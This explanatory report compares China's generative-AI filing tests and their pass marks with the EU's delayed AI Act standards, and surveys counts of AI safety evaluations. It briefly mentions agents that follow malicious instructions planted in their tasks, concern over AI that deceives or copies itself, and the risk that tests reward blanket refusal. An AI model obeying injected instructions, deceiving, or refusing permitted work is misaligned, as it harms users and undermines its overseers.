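The legal basis for China's test requirements is a set of interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their models before release. The measures set broad aims, such as upholding core socialist values and avoiding discrimination, which the cybersecurity committee TC260 turned into tests.

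TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, in February 2024 as a technical document, which ranks below a national standard. It published a draft national standard that May. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, notes that the text did not become public until two months after it was issued. By December 2025, CSET had not found the full text of two companion standards, on data labelling and training data, that were also issued in April.

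The national standard keeps most of the figures in TC260-003, but their status is weaker. In TC260-003, the pass rates are requirements ("shall") and the sizes of the question banks are recommendations ("should"). The main text of the national standard keeps only two of the percentages, a limit on bad material in each data source and a 90% pass rate for answers. The other sample sizes and pass rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". TC260-003 also told providers to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. The national standard drops these numbers and lets each provider set its own limit.

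### How a recommended standard gains force

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, so the pressure to follow it comes from the filing procedure. A firm must file a chatbot with the authorities before opening it to the public, and TC260-003 calls for a safety assessment report with the filing. SESEC describes TC260-003 as a clear standard for the assessment under Article 17. A firm could use other safety measures, but it would have to prove that they worked equally well.

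The firm can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, at least three people in positions of responsibility, including its legal representative, must sign the report.

Applications that call a model someone else has already filed go through a simpler registration with the local internet regulator. In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also instructs applications already in use to display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Users can therefore check whether a chatbot has been through the procedure, but not how well it did.

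### Training data, keywords and questions

The first requirements concern training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the provider must check a random sample of its content. If more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must then repeat the check on the collected data and filter all of it before training.

Assessors next take two samples of each type of data, such as text or images. People check one sample, of at least 4,000 items, and software checks the other, of at least 10% of the total. The software check has a higher pass mark, perhaps because it searches for cruder signs of unsuitable material. If a set of 100 million documents just reached the 96% required in the manual check, about 4 million of them would still contain material that the filters were supposed to remove.

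The provider also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to detect forbidden content. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks listed under socialist values and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500.

To test the model itself, the provider builds three banks of questions and updates them monthly. The largest is for checking whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks. The second contains questions the model should refuse. The third contains questions it should answer even though they touch on sensitive subjects, such as gender, health, and China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

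| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
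| Questions to refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last two tests check for opposite faults, refusing too little and refusing too much. This is good design, because a model that refused everything would do very well on the main test, since a refusal seldom contains anything illegal, but would fail the last one. If a model is built for one field, the firm may leave unrelated subjects out of the bank of questions to answer, provided it adds them to the bank of questions to refuse.

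### What the 31 risks cover

The standard sorts the risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 100 |
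| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, privacy, defamation | 140 |
| Unsuitable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical or financial information | 40 |

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting people to subvert state power, harming national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism or social instability. The other five in the first group are mixed, because developers elsewhere also try to stop their models from promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, but "false and harmful information" can cover a true report that officials dislike. The remaining 23 are mostly ordinary harms.

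CSET, by contrast, describes the draft as aimed mainly at content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Its examples include pornography, hate speech and defamation, so the disagreement is partly about how to label the content. But politics matters more than three risks out of 31 suggest, because the keyword list and the refusal test cover only the first two groups. A firm can also fill much of the main bank with political questions if it expects officials to care most about those.

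The tests barely cover severe dangers from advanced AI. TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or pass rate to this instruction, which the national standard dropped. A question about making nerve gas could still fall under terrorism or danger to health, but it would test whether one answer is acceptable, not whether the model could guide an amateur through the whole process.

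Zhang and colleagues recommend compulsory evaluations for catastrophic risks, concluding that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and security problems. In a sign of official interest, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 and judged two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code, which the filing tests don't measure.

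### What a score of 90% can hide

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 90% of all the questions that a firm might ask. In a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points either way. The sample is therefore large enough to separate good models from clearly worse ones. A model with a true rate of 92% passes about 99% of the time, and one at 88% passes about 3% of the time. (If the firm draws 1,000 questions from a bank of only 2,000, the score is within about 1.3 points of the rate for the whole bank, but the bank may still be unrepresentative.)

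Repeated attempts would weaken the test. A model with a true rate of 89% has about a 17% chance of passing on a single draw, but about a 60% chance of passing on at least one of five independent draws. The test instructions don't limit the number of draws.

A bigger problem is that the 90% threshold applies only to the total. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk but no minimum pass rate. With 1,000 questions spread evenly over 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A model that fails every question on one risk, such as privacy, and answers the rest acceptably scores about 97%.

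The uneven minimums allow more than this. If a bank of 2,000 contains only the required 20 questions on a commercial or personal-rights risk, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A model could fail every question on nine such risks and still score about 91%. The refusal test has the same gap. If a bank of 500 contains 20 questions on each risk, a sample of 300 will include about 12 on any one risk. A model that answered all 12 questions on one risk and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96% and pass.

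Firms could also raise a score through the choice of questions. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130, which leaves 870 to the firm's discretion, and the standard sets no level of difficulty. Suppose a model passes 84% of the required questions and 99% of the easy ones that the firm adds. Its rate for the whole bank is

(0.84 × 1,130 + 0.99 × 870) / 2,000 ≈ 90.5%.

A separate minimum for every risk would solve much of this, but it would require larger samples. At 30 questions per risk, the margin of error is about 11 points. A model with a true rate of 95% on every risk would have only about a 14% chance of reaching 90% on all 31. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 140 questions per risk, or about 4,300 in total, which is a lot for human graders but not for software. CAICT had developed a benchmark of 400,000 Chinese prompts by early 2024, according to Global Voices'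 *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025).

### Who writes the questions

The firm being assessed, or an agency it hires, builds the question banks and draws the samples, so its position is much like that of the English ambulance trusts that timed their own responses. Firms also helped to set the pass marks. The national standard lists about 40 drafting organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, alongside universities and state bodies. The firms know better than most officials what a model can do, but they also had an interest in pass marks they could reach.

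The standard suggests that firms use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but nothing requires firms to keep the questions used for training apart from those in the final assessment. A model could learn the right responses to 2,000 questions and do much worse when a user words one differently. Monthly updates help only if the new questions really differ from the old ones, and the standard doesn't specify how many must change.

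Officials provide a partial check by asking questions of their own. Davies (2024) reported in *Communist AI?* that CAC staff were testing models' responses on politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a special team from the regulator had audited it in its conference room. The company failed its first attempt. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the employee as saying "the reason wasn't very clear", so the company asked its peers, made some guesses and passed the second time. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* adds that the process took several months.

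These accounts are from 2024, before the national standard. They show that at least one firm failed and had to make changes, so the procedure was more than a formality. They also suggest that passing depended partly on learning what officials disliked, which can't be seen from the published numbers.

Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, describes a system that controls what goes into a model and tests the model before release. By the end of 2025, firms could pay agencies to prepare their models for the 2,000-question test, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. Such preparation can improve a model's behaviour beyond the test as well as its score. Checking whether it did so here would require testing the same models on questions that neither the firms nor the agencies had seen, and no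 such results have been published.

Some developers also add software that replaces problematic answers in real time, according to Asia Business Daily. The standard defines model-generated content as the original output, before any further processing, so a firm that follows it can't count these replacements towards the 90%. A service may therefore be more tightly controlled in use than its test score indicates.

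### 1,245 services

The CAC's latest notice reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, and that 955 applications built on filed models had registered locally. The number of filed services was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 988 at the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed filing, including one that imitates human interaction.

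The filing total is better evidence of uptake than anything available for most Chinese AI standards, because the provider of each listed product had to complete a safety procedure. But the total combines services filed under TC260-003 with those filed under the national standard, and it doesn't include scores. The CAC doesn't say how many firms failed or gave up, or how many services operate without filing. Without those figures, a rise from 748 to 1,245 could mean that more products are safe, that more products exist, or that the test has become easier to pass.

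Local governments already treat the number of models filed as an achievement. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city has filed more than 200 models, 30% of the national total. If other cities start competing on this number, local officials may help firms prepare better applications or encourage them to file small variants of the same model. There is no evidence yet of a rush of filings like the one in patents.

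Inspections in 2026 suggest that completing the procedure doesn't guarantee continued compliance. Police inspected registered models and services across the country and found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies they checked. The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau did not publish the number of companies (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). More than 200 services also failed to meet general cybersecurity requirements. According to the bureau, one leading developer had not controlled the qualifications and training of its outsourced data labellers, although the standard requires firms to train and assess these workers.

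The 60% figure can't be applied to all filed services, because police may have chosen companies they already suspected. A "problem" could also be anything from missing paperwork to a data set full of illegal material. Still, a firm's own assessment should have caught these faults.

The CAC ran a separate campaign against abuses in AI applications. By July it had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved. The 14,000 products are about 14 times the number of services filed by the end of June, so the national filing list probably omits much of the market that worries the regulator. The campaign's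 totals are also counts of output and don't show how serious the violations were.

### What outside tests find

Most outside tests of Chinese models in these years looked at politics. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen the same questions in simplified Chinese, using accounts set to New York. RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* concludes that state propaganda and censorship are built into all three. American officials have run a similar test, scoring how closely answers to standard questions in Chinese and English follow the party line, according to a memo described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*.

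RSF's result is roughly what the political part of the filing test is meant to produce. The CAC would consider it a success, while RSF considers it a harm, so higher scores on these questions don't show that a model is safer without an argument about who is being protected. It is also unclear how much the test contributed to the result, because models trained on censored Chinese websites would probably repeat official views anyway.

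There is less evidence on ordinary harms such as fraud, bad medical advice and invasion of privacy, which matter to users under any government. No published study compares their frequency before and after the tests began, or between filed and unfiled services. CAICT's finding on code-writing models comes closest to an outside check on a practical danger, but the filing tests do not cover that risk.

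### What pass marks can do that a count cannot

The pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 apply to each product separately, so a firm can't meet them by producing more documents. Anyone with access to a model can also check whether it passes. If a regulator doubts a reported score of 93%, it can write 1,000 new questions and repeat the test.

The procedure also covers the compliance step, at least at the time of filing. The Hangzhou company had to make changes before it could pass, and the regulator could keep its service from the public until then. Few of the cases so far give officials that much power over a real product. The company faced months of delay and some guesswork, which may be harder on a small firm than on Alibaba.

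Pass marks, like other thresholds, give a firm at 91% no official reward for reaching 98%. Customers or the fear of a later inspection may still give it reasons to improve, and the CAC could add another by publishing scores for each of the 31 risks, along with the number of firms that failed at the first attempt. Firms' assessment reports should already contain most of the data the CAC would need.

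## The European Union's requested standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested standards on ten subjects that these duties cover, rather than a set number of standards. A committee can't fulfil such a request by writing whichever standards are easiest, as it could with China's target of 50 new AI standards by 2026. However, the standards were late, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties.

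### Ten subjects and no quota

The European Commission made its first request, M/593, in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced it with M/613. Both requests cover the same subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (checking a system or its provider against the law).

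The request leaves the number of documents open. It calls for "standard(s)" on each subject, so one document may cover several subjects, or several documents may share one. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) contains slides that the drafting committee prepared for national governments. They list five main standards and supplementary ones on datasets, bias and computer vision. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith complains that some sources wrongly put the number as high as 40.

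The Commission also specified what the standards should contain. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's own scientists, says that a document that only gives guidance can't serve the legal purpose, because it has no requirements for a system to meet. The brief also warns against large numbers of abstract requirements. It asks for standards that focus on risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas existing international standards mostly protect the aims of the organisation using AI. For example, a bank might consider a biased credit-scoring model a small risk to its profits, even though the applicants it wrongly rejects could lose a home.

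### How a standard gains legal force

The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National bodies appoint its experts, who write drafts in working groups. A finished draft goes to a public consultation called the Enquiry, and then normally to a formal vote.

The Commission reviews the published standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard then gives a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the system breaks the law. A provider may demonstrate compliance without using the standard, but this is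 likely to cost more and be less certain.

A standard that the Commission doesn't cite has no such effect, even if it was approved by a vote. The European Commission described its criteria for citing standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product more than the firm's competence or resources. The European Parliament or a member state can object even after a standard is cited, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation.

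In February 2025, before any standard was finished, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope, and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, as a way to meet the Act's duty to have a quality management system. It found that the standard differed from the Act in its purpose and its basic understanding of risk. Adopting it would have quickly covered one of the ten subjects, and would probably have been the obvious choice under a count target.

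### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | First request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| June 2025 | Second request, with a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten the procedure and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Approval of the first standard; EU law postpones the high-risk duties |
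| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |

The second deadline was only ten weeks after the second request, and JTC 21 missed it as well. There was no fine. CEN and CENELEC only had to report to the Commission every three months and explain any difficulties.

Several things slowed the work. According to Smith, the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down, and the standards bodies had limited resources. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that experts had trouble agreeing even on which new documents to start and what each should cover. Many of the committee's members had never drafted a standard before, according to its slides. By Smith's count, the committee had attracted hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and having so many probably made agreement more valuable and harder to reach.

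Between 14 and 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public Enquiry. If the Enquiry went well, the standard would skip the formal vote.

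Normally, a committee can use comments from the Enquiry to improve a draft before the vote. If the vote were skipped, JTC 21 would address comments only in the next version, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication. A draft might therefore be published with a serious gap that a reviewer had already found.

CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary of the dispute, reports that several committee members objected to the shortened procedure, warning of weaker consensus and serious unintended consequences. The fast-tracked drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects experts disagree on most. Supporters replied that the public could still comment and that the measures were temporary. Neither side had results to cite, because no standard had yet completed the shortened procedure.

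### The first standard, and the rest

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be finished. It was about to enter its Enquiry when the boards met in October 2025, so it was probably not one of the six late drafts. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, which suggests that EN 18286 didn't skip the vote either. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, so the Commission's review took about three months at most.

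The other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its researchers keep up to date. That left the boards ten weeks to meet their own aim of having the key standards ready by the end of the year. The request expires on 28 February 2027. Three and a half years after the first request, the Commission had cited a standard on only one of the ten subjects, though some drafts may be close to publication.

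The requested standards largely don't cover the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots. The Act has separate duties for their developers, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for those duties. The Commission refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity. A hiring tool built on such a model would still have to meet the high-risk requirements as a complete system.

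### Why the duties moved to 2027 and 2028

The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU published the change nine days before the first of these duties would have taken effect.

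According to the regulation's preamble, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because standards were delayed and national governments had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act requires. Firms and other interested parties had also asked for simpler rules. It isn't possible to say whether the EU would have postponed the duties if only the standards had been late, but their absence gave supporters of a delay a strong practical argument.

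Legally, the duties could have applied without a delay, because standards are optional and the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and was considering guidance instead. Smith uses radio equipment to show what can happen without standards. Until a standard on certain cybersecurity duties was ready in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan to pay outside assessors instead of assessing themselves. This was expensive, but it gave the public some protection in the meantime.

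*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the postponement mainly gave Brussels more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. On this view, finishing the standards would solve only part of the problem, because a clear description of how to meet the duties helps a firm less if it finds the duties themselves too heavy.

### The Ombudsman's request for openness

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public couldn't see who was writing rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

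The Commission answered that it didn't have the affiliations. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. The code of conduct also forbids members to reveal who said what without permission, except where official minutes already do. A questionnaire in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This is some evidence against the charge of domination, but an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the groups with the most members may not write most of the text. The Commission added that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management.

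The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. But she also suggested several ways the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the suggestions two days later.

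The law is unsettled on whether the public may see minutes and agendas. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter that the court had not decided whether this applies to drafting documents. The Commission thinks it doesn't, and argues that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

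Secrecy makes it difficult to test the objections to the shortcut. The small group could drop a demanding requirement because its members found it unnecessary, which might be good editing, or because they had run out of time, which would weaken the standard for no good reason. An outsider who saw only the finished text couldn't tell which had happened.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 describes how a provider should organise its work. The October 2025 draft, which CEN put out for comment, covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to withdrawal. The provider has to identify which legal requirements apply, decide how to meet them, give named people responsibility and check that staff are competent. It also needs procedures for testing, managing data, controlling suppliers, approving changes, monitoring systems in use and reporting serious incidents.

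An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system might affect. It is "informative", which means a provider can follow the standard without following the annex.

An auditor can check much of this by looking for records. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The auditor can check that the company has a written test plan, that someone ran the tests before release, that a manager with the right authority approved the result, and that complaints from rejected applicants reached the team that could fix the tool. The auditor can also interview staff to find out whether they know the procedures.

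It is harder to judge whether the company set the right test. Suppose it accepted a gap of up to 10 percentage points between how often the tool wrongly rejects qualified women and qualified men. It then measured a gap of 8 points, recorded it and released the tool. Even with perfect records, the tool would still wrongly reject 8 more qualified women than men in every 100 of each. Whether that is acceptable depends on the law and on the standards for risk, data and accuracy, which JTC 21 has not finished. The October draft refers readers to the risk management standard for more on fundamental rights, but that standard was then only a working draft.

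The draft defines effectiveness as the extent to which "planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". By that definition alone, a firm with modest plans could be highly effective. But the draft also explains quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so a firm can't simply choose easy goals. This is an advantage over general management standards, provided that someone checks whether the plans comply with the law and whether the firm carried them out.

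EN 18286 is an exception to the Commission's preference for requirements on products. The Commission presumably accepted this because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system. Citation of a standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the legal requirements the standard covers, so a provider that fully follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its AI system is accurate and robust.

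### From publication to safer products

EN 18286 has completed output, the first of the four steps. The Commission's citation gives firms a good reason to use it, but nobody has published figures on uptake, and most providers don't need a compliant system before December 2027. It is too early to know whether the standard "changes everything", as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) asserts, and the article comes from the organisations that produced the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI because the standard turns legal duties into processes that people can verify. The argument is plausible, but it concerns how the standard should work rather than what it has achieved.

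Compliance will depend partly on who checks it. Article 43 of the Act lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, with biometric systems the main exception. Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, but the provider judges its own work, as firms can in China's filing tests. Authorities can still inspect a provider, and the records that EN 18286 requires should make inspections easier.

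The best available evidence for the final step comes from older management-system certificates. ISO 9001 covers quality management, and ISO 14001 covers how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Both standards mainly regulate how a firm works, and certifiers check its procedures and records. Economists have had decades to study what happened to firms that adopted them.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) followed nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing firms that adopted ISO 9001 with matched firms that didn't. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries didn't. As with the certified manufacturers in Zhejiang, the commercial differences may partly reflect which firms sought certification.

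The evidence on ISO 14001 is more encouraging. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,700 industrial sites in the United States and found that joining the programme improved compliance with government regulations. It used a statistical model to allow for the possibility that sites with better records were more likely to join. Such models depend on assumptions about why sites join, so the result is less certain than one from an experiment. Still, this is the closer parallel to EN 18286, whose main purpose is to help firms comply with the law.

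A third study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), examined outside inspection. It compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than the two studies of certificates. It shows that visits from inspectors with legal powers can reduce actual harm. It doesn't prove that inspections work better than management systems, because the studies covered different firms and years.

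### The implants that passed

A check on management systems can fail badly, as it did with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse, which secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. EU law required a certifier to assess its quality system, and the company hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

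The court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or read the company's business records, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. The company's purchase ledger might have shown that it wasn't buying enough medical silicone for the implants it sold. The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices, and certifiers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

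The case shows that a satisfactory audit of a firm's management system doesn't prove that its product is safe. It doesn't show how often certificates mislead, since it is only one fraud, and no management standard can stop every determined liar. But someone had to open an implant to find out whether it was safe. The equivalent for the hiring tool would be to run it on applications that the company had never seen, including pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex.

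Software is easier to check in some ways. An authority with access to the tool could run thousands of test applications in an afternoon, and an AI provider can't hide a cheap ingredient in the same way. But a provider can update a model overnight, so a test result may soon be out of date. The draft of EN 18286 addresses this with rules on changes and monitoring, so a good management system can catch later changes that a single product test would miss.

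### A thin standard now or a good one later

Because the standards were delayed, firms spent years without knowing what would satisfy the law, and people affected by high-risk AI must wait 16 months longer for the main protections in areas such as hiring and policing. Nobody has measured how much harm the duties would have prevented in those months. So far, the only evidence against the shortcut is a warning from committee members that haste would lower quality.

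A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a thorough standard would prevent 1 unit of harm a month and a thin one would prevent 0.5, and that the duties apply as soon as a standard is ready. Over five years, a thorough standard that arrives 16 months late prevents 44 units. A thin one that arrives on time and stays in force prevents only 30. But if JTC 21 replaces the thin standard with a thorough one after *r* months, the total is

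0.5*r* + (60 − *r*) = 60 − 0.5*r*,

which is more than 44 if the replacement comes within 32 months. With these invented figures, publishing early is better only if the committee keeps its promise to revise quickly.

That is doubtful, because once a standard is in force, the pressure of a legal deadline disappears, and firms that have paid to comply with the first version have little reason to want a stricter one. Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. JTC 21's revision could well be faster, since AI standards attract more political attention than cement standards and the committee would already have the comments from the Enquiry.

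The presumption of conformity also makes a weak standard more harmful than the calculation assumes. If the duties apply without a standard, a provider has to show that its system meets the law. If the Commission cites a weak standard, a provider can follow it and leave the authorities to prove that something is wrong. A weak standard could therefore protect people less than no standard, as long as the duties apply either way. This is the best argument for the Commission's insistence on quality, but it would have been more persuasive if the EU had kept the original dates.

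The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, which gives some protection against haste because JTC 21 gains little from publishing one that the Commission then rejects. But if most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, the Commission will have to cite drafts it considers mediocre, write its own specifications, let the duties begin without standards, or ask for another postponement. CEN and CENELEC could help people judge that choice by publishing the unresolved Enquiry comments with each fast-tracked standard, which would show the faults the committee had left for the next version.

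## Counting AI safety evaluations and safety policies

While the EU waited for its standards, governments and companies were testing AI models and publishing safety policies. Officials, campaigners and researchers count these tests and policies too, but few of the numbers are targets.

### Reports, promises and grades

Most counts of evaluations only cover past work. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published findings from research on more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). That number is a measure of how much evidence the institute had rather than a quota.

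Counts of AI safety evaluations are hard to compare because there is no agreed definition of a single evaluation. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. This could count as one evaluation, as seven (one per model), as 19 (one per benchmark), or as up to 133 if every model took every test. The centre's most useful finding, which doesn't depend on the count, was that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

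Developers describe their own tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. They choose which tests to include, and a long list is good publicity, so they have a small incentive to add tests even though nobody sets a target number.

Safety policies come closer to having a target that can be counted. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish policies explaining how they would assess severe risks from their models and what they would do if they couldn't keep those risks low enough. In effect, this set a target of one document per company by the next summit, in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. In China, an industry alliance organised similar signed commitments.

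A tally of policies shows which companies have published none, but it misses changes in the companies' commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays objections from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Calvin objects that the latest version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that risks were under control. He also objects that the company wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding rules for models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. A tally would still list Anthropic as having a safety policy, and the second framework would raise the count of its documents.

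Grades can take more into account than counts can. In July 2025 the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded seven companies on 33 indicators with the help of an expert panel. The highest overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. A public grade mildly rewards or penalizes a company, which gives it a reason to improve its safety work, though it may improve only the documents that the panel reads.

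### How a country could reach a higher tier

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, rates countries instead of companies. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge helped lead its November 2026 report. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the safety group SaferAI. The report places each of 24 countries in one of five tiers, from S (best) to D, on each of 22 indicators. It doesn't add up the tiers or rank the countries. According to its appendix, the tiers depend on key arrangements and recorded actions "rather than counts".

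One indicator concerns standards. It asks whether a country

- has published a national AI standard, which may be an unchanged copy of an international one;
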